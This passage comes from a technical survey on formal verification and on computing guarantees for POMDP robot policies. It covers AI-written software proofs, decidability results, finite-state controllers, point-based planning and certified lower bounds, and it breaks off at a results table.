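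Claude's proofs run to about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Tolmach and Klaus note that verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, took years of expert work. That project proved that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires, which is a stronger result than proving that programs do not crash, as Claude mostly did. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format matches the published standard.

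The project also produced direct evidence for premise 1. According to OpenNET, while attempting the proofs Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Some had gone undetected for years. A false theorem has no proof, so a failed attempt can lead directly to the input that breaks the program, however rare that input is.

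Anthropic states that the proofs cover only single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, running on a model of the RISC-V processor architecture and the Linux operating system. They do not cover errors caused by loading libraries at run time or by faulty hardware. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load them at run time, so the versions in daily use differ slightly from the ones Claude verified. The guarantee also applies only to the chosen entry points and does not rule out other kinds of bug. Claude found no proof for some targets, and Anthropic is publishing those specifications as well.

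Other researchers have begun to close the gap between the model and common hardware. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about a complete program on an x86 processor, from when Linux starts it until it exits. The proof assumes that the processor matches the one in the developers' test machine, that Linux grants the program's requests for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The theorem also allows the program to crash during start-up. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about verification but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified", so details such as Leip's assumptions matter.

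### What cheaper proofs change for a robot

If proofs took little effort, the designers of the junction robot could prove that its compiled code never crashes, that its counter always equals the true difference between left and right readings, and that it never sends the command to pass before the lead reaches eight. They could repeat the proofs after every software update, whereas a test record would start again from zero. They could also prove the requirement for many versions of the model instead of one.

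All these theorems are about the code or the model, and neither includes the sensor's accuracy until someone measures it. This was less of a problem for the library proofs, because the RISC-V instruction set is a written standard that chip makers design their processors to match. An observation function has to describe physical conditions, such as a wet floor, that nobody designed to match it.

AI can draft the model too, but so far less reliably than it writes proofs. Tolmach and Klaus report a benchmark in which frontier models wrote formal models of existing software, scoring almost 100 per cent for syntax but only about 46 per cent for agreement with the code. When asked to model one widely used program, Claude essentially reproduced the appendix of the research paper describing the program's algorithm. Engineers can find such mistakes in a model of software by running the model and the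 program on the same inputs and comparing the results, but they have to check a model of a robot against measurements, which are slow to take and never complete.

Even so, a proof can greatly reduce the amount of testing. Suppose the designers take 1,000 test readings and 850 are correct. They can then be 95 per cent confident that the sensor's accuracy is at least 0.83. If it is, a robot that waits for a lead of nine meets the hazard with probability below one in a million. The designers therefore need only a thousand readings and a short calculation, instead of three million clean passes.

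The saving depends on the assumption that errors in the readings are independent. If a reflection makes every reading wrong at one junction in 10,000, the robot meets the hazard about once in 10,000 passes however long it waits, which is a hundred times the proven bound. Had the designers taken their 1,000 readings at 1,000 different junctions, they would have had only a 10 per cent chance of including such a junction, and it would have appeared as one more wrong reading among 150. To show by testing alone that fewer than one junction in a million has this fault, they would again need about three million junctions. Alternatively, they could find a physical reason why such reflections cannot occur, or add a second sensor that does not rely on light.

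## Which guarantees can be computed at all

Given a model and a formula, a designer wants an algorithm that returns the highest possible satisfaction probability and a policy that achieves it. Fast algorithms for this exist if the agent sees its full state. Fijalkow and colleagues note that one can compute the highest probability of reaching a target in an MDP in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. It helps that some optimal policy for this task always takes the same action in the same state. An MDP with ten states and three actions has only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such policies, so an algorithm could try them all.

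With hidden state there is no such finite list, because a policy has to choose an action for every belief and beliefs form a continuum. There may also be no best policy. At the junction, waiting for a larger lead is always slightly safer, so better policies need ever more memory. The guarantees an algorithm can still compute depend on the formula, the required probability, and any limits on time or memory.

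### The best probability of reaching a target

In 2003 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon published a proof that no algorithm can compute the highest probability of reaching a target in every POMDP, or even approximate it usefully. Even if this probability is known to be either at least 0.99 or at most 0.01, no algorithm can always tell which. Answering 0.5 every time gives an error of at most 0.5, and no algorithm can guarantee a much smaller error.

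The proof uses probabilistic automata, which are equivalent to POMDPs without useful observations:

1. A probabilistic automaton reads a word one letter at a time and changes state at random, with probabilities that depend on its current state and the letter. It accepts the word if it ends in an accepting state.
2. To turn the automaton into a POMDP, make each letter an action and give every state the same observation. Add an action "stop", which leads to the target from accepting states and to a dead end from all others.
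3. The agent receives no information, so its policy amounts to a word followed by "stop". Choosing at random between words cannot beat the best of them. The highest probability of reaching the target is therefore the highest acceptance probability that any word achieves or approaches.
4. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, state the result for automata. For any fixed ε between 0 and ½, no algorithm can separate automata that accept some word with probability at least 1 − ε from those that accept every word with probability at most ε.

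The result for automata goes back to Condon and Lipton (1989). In their construction, the word is supposed to record the run of a computer program, and the automaton checks whether numbers in consecutive steps match. An automaton with finitely many states cannot store large numbers, but it can compare them by tossing coins. Suppose it reads a block of n letters and then a block of m letters. It looks for two kinds of rare event:

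- evidence of a mismatch, when two tosses per letter all land heads throughout the first block or throughout the second, with probability about 4⁻ⁿ + 4⁻ᵐ;
- evidence of a match, when one toss per letter lands heads throughout both blocks, in either of two attempts, with probability about 2 · 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᵐ⁾.

If n = m, evidence of a match and evidence of a mismatch are equally likely. If the numbers differ by five, evidence of a mismatch is 16 times as likely as evidence of a match. One comparison usually produces no evidence of either kind, but the word can repeat the record as often as necessary. Some word has an acceptance probability close to one if and only if the program halts. No algorithm can decide which programs halt, so none can distinguish automata that have such a word from those that don't.

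The agent in this proof sees nothing, so the difficulty does not come from interpreting sensor readings. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) gives the intuition that there are finitely many states but infinitely many distributions over them, so an agent may have to search infinitely many plans to tell whether a solution exists.

### Why almost-sure reach-avoid depends only on the support

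Reach-avoid becomes decidable if the policy must succeed with probability one. Fix a policy, and let p(s) be its probability of success when the true initial state is s. From belief b, its probability of success is

Σₛ b(s) p(s)

A policy's probability of success from a belief b is the average of p(s), its probability of success from each state s, weighted by b(s). This average equals one only if p(s) = 1 for every state with b(s) > 0. A policy that succeeds almost surely from a 50–50 belief over two states therefore also does so from a 99–1 belief over the same states. Almost-sure success depends only on the belief's support, which is the set of states with b(s) > 0, and there are finitely many supports.

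An algorithm can now find the winning region, treating the exit as a final state:

1. List all supports and discard those that contain a state in which the robot has met the hazard.
2. For each remaining support, keep only the actions after which every possible observation leads to another remaining support. Discard supports that have no such action.
3. Discard a support if, from at least one of its states, no sequence of kept actions can lead to the exit.
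4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

From any surviving support, the robot can choose at random among the kept actions. This keeps it in the winning region, so it never meets the hazard. From every state, some sequence of at most N kept actions can lead to the exit, where N is the number of pairs of a state and a support. Every block of N steps therefore reaches the exit with probability at least some fixed p > 0. The probability of missing the exit in k blocks is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which goes to zero. Conversely, an almost-sure policy can never reach a discarded support, because from there the policy would fail with positive probability. A shield can use the same winning region to block actions at runtime.

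At the junction, step 2 rules out passing on either side, because either might lead to the hazard. The only action left is to take a reading. Readings alone never lead to the exit, so step 3 discards the support {left, right}. The algorithm correctly finds that no policy passes safely with probability 1.

Now suppose one reading in a hundred identifies the side with certainty. Such a reading shrinks the support to {left} or {right}, from which the robot can pass safely, so {left, right} survives. A robot that waits for such a reading succeeds with probability one but needs 100 readings on average. In the original model, a robot that waits for a lead of four needs 5.7 readings on average and fails about once in a thousand passes.

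The algorithm can be slow, because a model with 20 states has about a million supports and one with 100 states has about 10³⁰. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) credits Baier, Bertrand and Größer (2008) and Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2010) with showing that the problem is EXPTIME-complete. It can be solved in exponential time and is as hard as any problem that can, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it can exist.

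Many robot models are easier than the worst case. Chatterjee and colleagues reduced the running time of a related algorithm from exponential in the number of states to exponential in the size of the largest support the robot can reach. This support is often small, and their program solved standard examples from the robotics literature efficiently.

### Recurrence, persistence and growing memory

Researchers use parity conditions to handle all LTL formulas together. A parity condition gives every state a number, called its priority, and a run satisfies the condition if the smallest priority that appears infinitely often is even. Every LTL formula becomes a parity condition on the product of the POMDP and an automaton. Recurrence and persistence, called Büchi and coBüchi objectives in this literature, each need only two priorities.

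Almost-sure recurrence is decidable for much the same reason as almost-sure reach-avoid. The agent must be able to reach its target again with probability one from every support it might encounter, so it can never accept any risk of permanent failure.

Recurrence with positive probability does allow such risks. In the endless series of junctions, for example, a robot that waits for ever larger leads has a positive probability of never meeting a hazard, and so of passing infinitely many junctions, even if a single hazard would destroy it.

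We can now replace each junction with a copy of a probabilistic automaton. In every round the agent picks a word, and it continues only if the automaton accepts. If acceptance probabilities can come arbitrarily close to one, the agent can keep the risk of rejection below 1/4 in the first round, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on. These risks add up to at most 1/2, so the agent continues forever with probability at least 1/2. If acceptance probabilities never exceed some c < 1, the chance of surviving n rounds is at most cⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. An algorithm for positive-probability recurrence would therefore also decide whether acceptance probabilities can come arbitrarily close to one. Gimbert and Oualhadj proved in 2010 that no algorithm can decide this. Baier, Bertrand and Größer had already proved in 2008 that positive-probability recurrence is undecidable.

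*Revelations* uses similar rounds to prove that almost-sure parity is undecidable. In this version, a failure does not end the run, and the agent must succeed infinitely often and fail only finitely often. As at the junctions, it can do so almost surely if its risks shrink quickly enough, but not if every round carries a risk of at least some fixed size. Baier, Bertrand and Größer showed that almost-sure persistence alone is undecidable.

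However, persistence with positive probability is decidable. The agent only needs some chance of reaching a state from which a policy can avoid the unwanted states with certainty. It can then follow that policy without knowing whether it has reached such a state.

### Memory limits and deadlines

No real controller has unlimited memory, so Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol asked whether a finite-state controller can satisfy a parity condition almost surely or with positive probability. Both questions are decidable. If any finite-state controller succeeds in a model with n states and d priorities, then one with at most 2³ᵈⁿ memory states also does, so an algorithm needs to consider only finitely many memory sizes. For ten states and two priorities, the bound is 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸. In some models, a finite-state controller achieves persistence almost surely, but no controller that remembers only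 the support does.

Limit-sure satisfaction and the best probability of reaching a target remain uncomputable when the agent is restricted to finite memory, because every word in the proof by Madani, Hanks and Condon is finite and a finite-state controller can store it. Asadi and colleagues showed that limit-sure reachability becomes computable if a small number of memory states is fixed in advance. It is then NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

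In *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, Chatterjee and Chmelík (2013) found a similar pattern for long-run average rewards between 0 and 1. Deciding whether a finite-state controller can almost surely achieve an average of 1 is EXPTIME-complete, but the problem is undecidable if the controller can have infinite memory. It is also undecidable when the required average is below 1, even for finite-state controllers.

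A deadline of n steps makes every question decidable, because there are only finitely many possible histories and thus finitely many deterministic policies. If n is at most polynomial in the size of the model, deciding whether some policy can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it can be solved with polynomial memory but may take exponential time. The same problem is solvable in polynomial time if the agent sees its state, and NP-complete if it sees nothing (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026, *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*).

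Discounting has a similar effect to a deadline. According to *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026), stopping after N steps changes the discounted return by at most γᴺ · r / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and r is the largest reward in absolute value. With γ = 0.95 and r = 1, 149 steps are enough for an error below 0.01. The objective of eventually reaching a target has no discount factor, so no such formula gives a sufficient number of steps.

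The table shows what an algorithm can decide about the existence of a policy, and whether it can compute the best probability. An asterisk marks questions that become EXPTIME-complete if the policy must be a finite-state controller.

| Requirement | Probability one | Arbitrarily close to one | Above zero | Best probability, to any accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance (G ¬hazard) | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | Computable |
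| Reach-avoid (¬hazard U exit) | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable | Polynomial time | Not computable |
| Recurrence (G F dock) | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable | Undecidable* | Not computable |
| Persistence (F G dock) | Undecidable* | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | Not computable |
| Any LTL formula, as a parity condition | Undecidable* | Undecidable | Undecidable* | Not computable |
| Exit within n steps | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |

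The complexities are in terms of the size of the product, not of the original model. Limit-sure recurrence and persistence are undecidable because limit-sure reachability is a special case of both. If the robot stays at its dock forever once it arrives, then reaching the dock, visiting it infinitely often and eventually staying there are equivalent.

Avoidance is easier than the other requirements on endless runs. If no policy is certain to avoid the hazard in a model with n states, every policy reaches it within 2ⁿ steps with at least some fixed probability. The probability of avoidance then cannot come arbitrarily close to one, so limit-sure and almost-sure avoidance coincide. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* uses discounted rewards to approximate the best probability of avoidance. Its construction sends unsafe states to a dead end, and as the discount factor approaches one, maximising the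 expected reward becomes equivalent to maximising the probability of staying safe.

### Revealing POMDPs

Much of the undecidability disappears if the agent sometimes learns its exact state. In a revealing POMDP, whenever an action can lead to a state, it can do so with a signal that no other state produces. Each time the agent enters a state, it therefore has a positive probability of learning which state it is in. When it does, its belief gives that state probability one, so small uncertainties cannot accumulate indefinitely.

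| Question | General POMDPs | Revealing POMDPs |
|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure satisfaction of a parity condition | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Limit-sure satisfaction of a parity condition | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Best satisfaction probability, to any accuracy | Not computable | Exponential time |
| Best long-run average reward, to any accuracy | Not computable | EXPTIME-complete |
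| Whether a policy can reach a given reward in n steps | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

*Revelations* proved the almost-sure result by showing that a finite MDP whose states are supports can replace the POMDP. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues added the next two results in *Revealing POMDPs*. They also showed that an optimal policy always exists, so limit-sure and almost-sure satisfaction coincide. Their algorithm first finds the states from which the agent can succeed almost surely if it knows its current state. It then maximises the probability that the agent learns it is in one of them. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) proved the result for average rewards. Bovy and colleagues showed that revealing signals do not make planning for n steps any easier in the worst case.

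These algorithms may still be impractical. The method for approximating the best probability looks ahead a number of steps that depends on the model's smallest probability. The junction with a special signal in one reading out of a hundred has only four states and three actions. For an error of 0.01, the general formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps, although 459 readings are enough to receive the special signal with probability 0.99.

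Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie describe sensors that meet the condition. Each state variable has its own sensor, which reports either the exact value or nothing, as does a radio link that drops messages but never corrupts them. If the sensors fail independently, there is always some chance that all of them report at once. When each sensor works 90 per cent of the time, five sensors all report in 59 per cent of steps, and fifty all report in 0.5 per cent. The condition fails if one sensor works only when another does not, or if the robot enters a tunnel where it receives no signal.

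It also fails for sensors that can be wrong. No reading from the original junction sensor is conclusive, and none would be even if the sensor were 99.9 per cent accurate. A camera whose neural network sometimes misclassifies objects has the same problem.

*Revelations* also studies a weaker condition, under which the agent almost surely works out its exact state infinitely often, whatever policy it follows. A system that keeps restarting at random meets this condition if the agent can see each restart. A robot that can work out its exact state only at a charging dock fails it if the robot can choose never to visit the dock. Under this condition, almost-sure recurrence and persistence are decidable, but almost-sure parity in general is not.

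In the paper's small comparison on a revealing version of the tiger problem, three standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms that received the support as input did worse than the exact algorithm. They trained for only 10,000 steps with default settings, so the result is weak evidence of what longer training could achieve.

Revealing models can also help with POMDPs that are not revealing. A designer can add a small probability of learning the exact state to every transition and run the exact algorithm on the new model. The extra information cannot make success harder, so if no policy succeeds almost surely in the new model, none does in the original. However, the new model may have an almost-sure policy when the original has none, as happens when the special signal is added to the junction.

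Approximation is also possible for POMDPs that Fijalkow and colleagues call posterior-deterministic, in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. In these POMDPs the support never grows, and an algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a target to any accuracy. The junction is posterior-deterministic, even with its unreliable sensor, because its hazard does not move. A pedestrian who moves unpredictably while out of view would violate the condition.

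### What undecidability leaves open

A question that is undecidable in general may still be easy to answer for a particular model, and robots rarely face problems that encode the run of an arbitrary computer program. But no general test can identify all the models for which the best probability cannot be computed.

An algorithm can compute the exact satisfaction probability of a given finite-state controller. The controller and the POMDP together form a Markov chain with no choices left, so the probability can be found by solving a system of linear equations. For the robot that waits for a lead of three, the chain has 16 states: two sides for the hazard times seven counter values, plus two outcomes. Solving the equations gives 0.9945, which is also a proven lower bound on the best achievable probability.

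An algorithm could go through all finite-state controllers in order of size and keep the best one found so far, whose success probability is a lower bound on the optimum. For reaching a target, these bounds approach the optimum, because success within any fixed number of steps needs only finite memory. If some policy has a satisfaction probability above 0.99, the search eventually finds one and proves that its probability is that high. If none does, the search may go on forever, and no algorithm can recognise every such case. The search provides no upper bound that is sure to converge to the lower one. Fijalkow and colleagues note that the model checkers PRISM and Storm compute correct bounds on both sides, but do not guarantee that the two converge.

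Reinforcement learning cannot get around this limit. A neural network on a digital computer has finitely many possible memory contents, so it is also a finite-state controller, though an enormous one. If a training method always produced a policy within 0.4 of the best probability, computing that policy's own probability would show whether the best is at least 0.99 or at most 0.01, and no algorithm can always decide this. However, a designer who needs a probability of 0.99 only has to find one policy proven to achieve at least that, without knowing the best probability.

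## Finding a policy with a proven lower bound

Researchers look for policies with a proven lower bound in three main ways. They search among controllers with limited memory, they plan over beliefs, or they plan over beliefs with a reward that counts only the success an algorithm can guarantee. Some methods also give an upper bound, which shows how much a better policy could still gain.

### Finite-state controllers

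Once the designer fixes a finite-state controller, a model checker only has to analyse a finite Markov chain. If the requirement is an LTL formula, the checker builds this chain from the product POMDP. A run of the chain almost surely enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it visits every state in that set infinitely often. The checker finds these sets, keeps the ones that meet the automaton's acceptance condition, and solves linear equations for the probability of reaching them.

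Choosing the controller is harder. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) fixes the number of memory states at n and copies every state and observation of the POMDP n times. A memoryless policy for this larger model is then a controller with n memory states for the original one. Finding a good deterministic controller of fixed size is NP-complete, so an algorithm can always solve this problem in principle.

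However, the number of possible controllers grows quickly with the number of memory states. To wait for a lead of three, the junction robot must remember whether there is no lead, or a lead of one or two in either direction, which takes five memory states. For each of the ten combinations of memory state and reading, the designer chooses one of three actions and one of five next memory states, giving 15¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹¹, possible controllers. Waiting for a lead of four takes seven memory states, giving about 3 × 10¹⁸ possible controllers.

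The tool PAYNT groups finite-state controllers into families so that it doesn't have to try them one by one. It uses an MDP to compute an optimistic bound for a whole family. If even that bound is too low, it discards the family. Otherwise, it splits the family and continues. *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (2022) introduced the approach and found it competitive with the alternatives of the time. PAYNT finds good small controllers quickly but struggles when the task needs a lot of memory.

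Exploring the beliefs briefly can help this search. In *Search and Explore* (2023), the model checker Storm explored beliefs for at most one second and passed its result to PAYNT, which then found much better controllers, sometimes much faster. Longer exploration did not always help, because a better policy from Storm can lead PAYNT to add memory and search a much larger family of controllers. *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (2024) instead takes a policy that Storm has computed and learns a compact controller from it. The policy can also come from a trained neural network. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extracts a controller from such a network and then verifies it.

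A controller can also choose its actions and next memory states at random. Ahmadi, Sharan and Burdick (2020), in *Stochastic Finite State Control of POMDPs with LTL Specifications*, treat the probabilities of these choices as unknowns. The product then becomes a Markov chain with free parameters, and the task is to find the values that maximise the satisfaction probability. Their algorithm improves the controller step by step, can add memory states along the way, and can be stopped at any time. But Zhou and colleagues point out that such methods generally find only a local optimum for the chosen memory size.

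No algorithm can compute in general how much memory a task needs. If one could, trying every controller up to that size would settle questions that are known to be undecidable. For avoidance, at least, *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* proves that some finite amount is always enough: if any policy stays safe with probability above a threshold, so does some finite-state controller. The proof has three steps:

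1. Call a belief secure if some policy is certain to stay safe from it. From any other belief, every policy carries at least some fixed risk of failure within a fixed number of steps.
2. A run therefore has probability zero of staying safe forever without reaching a secure belief. If a policy's probability of staying safe exceeds the threshold, its probability of reaching a secure belief within some finite number of steps d also does.
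3. A controller can store the whole history for d steps and then switch to a finite-memory policy that stays safe with certainty.

The proof gives no way to compute d in advance, and storing every history of length d could take an enormous amount of memory.

### Point-based planning

Planning over beliefs avoids choosing a memory size. The planner stores each plan as an alpha vector, which lists the plan's probability of success from each state. For any belief, the average of these probabilities weighted by that belief is a lower bound on the best achievable probability of success. The planner uses the highest such bound.

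| Plan at the junction | Hazard left | Hazard right | Success at belief 0.5 in "left" | Success at belief 0.970 in "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass right now | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.970 |
| Pass left now | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.030 |
| Take one reading, then pass on the other side | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

A point-based planner picks beliefs that the agent is likely to reach and builds new alpha vectors for them. For each one, it tries every action, attaches the best stored plan to each observation that could follow, and keeps the best combination. It also maintains an upper bound on the value, which it may initialize by assuming that the agent will see its state.

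Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020) applied this approach to LTL in *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They form the product with an automaton and look for "success states", from which an agent that sees its state could satisfy the formula with probability one. Reaching a success state earns a reward of 1, and the planner SARSOP maximises the expected reward until its upper and lower bounds differ by less than a chosen ε.

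In one version of Rock Sample, a rover must collect a good rock, avoid bad ones and reach an exit. The method found a lower bound of 0.979 with a gap of 0.0009 for this 12,545-state problem in 87 seconds. A drone problem with 2,402 states was harder because the drone has to consider many possible positions for a ground agent outside its view. The planner ran out of memory after three and a half hours, with a lower bound of 0.94 and a gap of 0.019, above the target of 0.01.

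An error in the set-up can make a lower bound wrong, as one entry in the results table shows. For the formula "never visit C" on a 10 × 10 grid, the table gives a lower bound of 0.0099. But according to the paper, random movements eventually take the robot to C under every policy, so the true value should be 0. The reported figure is 1/101, and the model has 101 states, so the calculation probably counted an artificial end state as safe.

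Most point-based planners have error bounds only for discounted rewards. Ho, Feather and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives*, show that discounting can undervalue plans when the goal is to reach a target at any time. With a discount factor γ below one, a plan that needs n steps and succeeds with probability p may be worth only γⁿp. The lower bound is still valid but can be far too low, and the upper bound is invalid.

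At the junction, suppose the reward for passing safely shrinks by 5 per cent with every reading. Waiting for a lead of one, two or three is then worth 0.808, 0.847 or 0.804. The planner chooses a lead of two, and both of its bounds converge to 0.847. That policy's probability of success is higher, at 0.970, and larger leads would raise it further.

Setting γ to one, as Bouton and colleagues did, removes this error but also removes the guarantee that the planner finishes. Suppose the junction sensor is broken and always gives the same reading. The best probability of success is then 0.5. Taking a reading leaves the belief unchanged, so the upper bound for "take a reading" is the upper bound for the current belief. If that bound starts at 1, no update will lower it. The best probability of reaching a target in a POMDP is not computable in general, so Bouton and colleagues' claim that unlimited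 computing time would achieve any ε cannot be true of every POMDP.

Ho and colleagues adapt the search to such loops by merging repeated beliefs into a graph and periodically recomputing the upper bounds over the whole graph. Their lower bound converges to the best probability under certain conditions. In almost all of their tests, the algorithm produced better bounds than existing methods in less computing time.

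### Finite abstractions of the belief space

Another approach replaces the infinite set of beliefs with a finite model. Older methods place a regular grid over the beliefs and interpolate between its points. This gives an upper bound, because the best success probability is a convex function of the belief. But the grid quickly becomes too large as the number of states grows. If every probability is a multiple of one eighth, the grid has 24,310 points for ten states and about 3.5 × 10¹¹ for 101 states.

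*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) describes how Storm uses a refined grid for upper bounds and a different construction for lower bounds. For a lower bound, Storm unfolds the beliefs reachable from the initial one, stops at certain cut-offs, and uses the value of a known policy from there. At the junction, unfolding up to a lead of three and then passing gives the lower bound of 0.9945. The quality of the bound depends on what the agent can do at the cut-offs. If Storm has no known policy that is safe from there, the bound for an endless avoidance task may be zero even after Storm has explored millions of beliefs.

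For a robot with continuous positions, the abstraction itself introduces an error that the proof must cover. Haesaert, Nilsson and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Logic Control of POMDPs via Label-based Stochastic Simulation Relations*, do this for a simulated Mars rover that has to collect a sample without entering a region that contains an obstacle. The rover's belief about its position is a normal distribution, with a mean and a covariance matrix. The method works as follows:

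1. Ignore changes in the covariance and divide the possible means into a grid, here of about 800 cells.
2. Prove that if the real belief and its simplified version are close at one step, they are also close at the next with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. Plan on the grid, subtract δ at every step, and assume the worst wherever the grid leaves it unclear whether a proposition is true.

The remainder is a lower bound for the original belief model. In the rover example δ is 0.01, so the bound for a 30-step task can fall by up to 0.3. Position requirements in this method also refer to the mean of the belief, so the proof covers the rover's estimated position rather than its true one.

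### Rewards that count only guaranteed success

Point-based planners need a reward for success. This is easy to define for "reach the exit", but a recurrence task never ends, so the designer has to decide which beliefs to reward. The success states of Bouton and colleagues can give too much credit. An agent that sees its state may be able to satisfy the formula from each of two states, but by different actions. An agent that cannot tell the two states apart has to choose one action for both, and may therefore fail from one of them.

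Zhou and colleagues base their reward on what one policy can achieve from several states at once. A winning support is a set of states from which a single policy satisfies the formula with probability one, whichever of them is the true state. Write b(Θ) for the total probability that belief b gives to the states in a set Θ. The reward is:

- 1 if the whole support of b is a winning support;
- otherwise the largest b(Θ) over all winning supports Θ contained in the support of b;
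- 0 if it contains none.

At the junction, the single-state sets {left} and {right} are both winning supports, because a robot that knows which side the hazard is on can pass on the other. The reward is therefore the larger of the two beliefs, which is 0.5 at first, 0.85 after one reading, and 0.9945 when one side leads by three readings. A reward that added the beliefs in all winning states would already be 1 before the first reading, when a robot that passes has only an even chance of success.

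Pooling is valid when the same policy wins from all the states. In another of the paper's examples, repeating action a wins from states A and B, action c wins from state D, and state C is not in any winning support. If the belief assigns probability 0.3 to A, 0.2 to B, 0.1 to C and 0.4 to D, the reward is 0.5, from A and B together. Adding D would give 0.9, which no policy achieves.

The central theorem states that

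max over policies of Pr(φ) ≥ max over policies of E[ maxΘ b(Θ) ]

where φ is the formula and b is the belief at which the agent stops exploring. At that point the agent picks the winning support Θ with the most probability and follows its policy. The true state lies in Θ with probability b(Θ), and if it does, the run satisfies the formula almost surely. Averaging over the beliefs at which the agent might stop gives the right-hand side. The agent may also succeed when the true state lies outside Θ, but the bound does not count this.

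For recurrence, an agent that waits long enough before it commits can bring the bound as close as it likes to the satisfaction probability of any finite-state controller. This is because a controller's run almost surely settles into a part of the Markov chain that it never leaves, and for each memory state, the hidden states from which the run then succeeds form a winning support. Only policies whose memory keeps growing can do better.

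Zhou and colleagues handle other LTL formulas by translating them into automata with a recurrence condition. For persistence, the agent must use an extra action to declare when it has entered the final phase. The method can then certify some policies for persistence, even though almost-sure persistence is undecidable in general. But it cannot certify the policy of the robot that waits for larger and larger leads at an endless series of junctions, because that robot can never be certain that it has met its last hazard.

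### Computing the supports and searching for a policy

Because there can be far too many supports to list, Zhou and colleagues compute only some of the winning ones:

1. They find the parts of the product in which an agent that sees its state could stay forever and satisfy the recurrence condition. Any successful run must end in one of them.
2. They build a graph of the supports that contain at least one state from these parts.
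3. In this graph, they look for groups of supports within which the agent can stay forever and move from any support to any other.
4. They keep a group only if the agent can almost surely satisfy the condition from every hidden state in every support of the group.

The last check matters because a support may contain an accepting state at every visit even though the true state is always a different one. The remaining winning supports can be left out because the agent almost surely reaches a support in one of these groups from them.

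The policy comes from an adapted version of partially observable Monte Carlo planning, or POMCP, a tree search that Silver and Veness published in 2010. Each node of the tree stands for a history h. The search repeatedly samples a hidden state from the current belief and simulates a run from it. At each node it chooses the action a with the highest value of

V(h, a) + c · √(ln N(h) / N(h, a))

where V is the average result so far, N counts visits, and the constant c sets how strongly the search favours actions it has rarely tried.

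Ordinary POMCP assigns rewards to individual sampled states, but the new reward depends on the whole belief. Zhou and colleagues therefore compute the belief's exact support from the history and store it at every node. For each winning support contained in that support, they add an action that stops exploring and follows the winning support's policy. The action returns 1 if the sampled state lies in the winning support and 0 otherwise, so its average return estimates b(Θ).

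The search can also continue past the first winning support when doing so may raise the bound. In one example, a belief gives a winning support a probability of only 0.1, but one more step raises that probability to 0.73. Stopping at the first winning support would have fixed the bound at 0.1.

### A reported probability of 1 and an actual probability of 0

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the danger of an optimistic reward with a model that has nine main states, s0 to s8. The agent starts in s0 and can move left, right or down. It must never enter s2 or s7, and it must visit s3 or s8 infinitely often.

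The only winning support is {s8}. The tree search finds the moves right, down, down, left, down, which take the agent through s1, s3, s6 and s5. The last move leads to s8 with probability 0.8 and to the forbidden s7 with probability 0.2. The agent then follows the policy for s8, for example by alternating right and down. If it is in s8, it satisfies the formula almost surely, so the satisfaction probability is at least 0.8.

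The method of Bouton and colleagues treats s3 as a success state, so its planner reports a satisfaction probability of 1 as soon as the agent reaches s3 and does not plan properly after that. The agent has to move left after s3 to reach s8, but the resulting policy never does, and it satisfies the formula with probability 0.

The reward caused this problem, since the planner correctly maximised it. The problem need not arise when success means reaching a state that completes the task, as in the Rock Sample and drone experiments. For recurrence and persistence, however, the earlier method's reported bounds are not certificates.

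The paper also compares its policy with a controller with only one memory state, which achieves 0 as well. This is a weak test of finite-state controllers, because seven memory states are enough to store the five opening moves and the alternation that follows. A model checker could then confirm the bound of 0.8.

The search produces only estimates. In the published log, its estimated value rises from 0.766 at the first step to 0.797 at the last, and 792 of 1,000 sampled states lie in s8 before the agent commits. The proof of 0.8 needs the exact belief, which is easy to compute here but may be hard to compute in a large model.

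### Results on larger models

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on three standard problems: a robot in an office hallway, Rock Sample with two rocks, and a grid with traps. They used 30,000 simulations per planning step on a single processor thread. The table gives selected results.

| Model | Task | States in product | Time to build reward | Search time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
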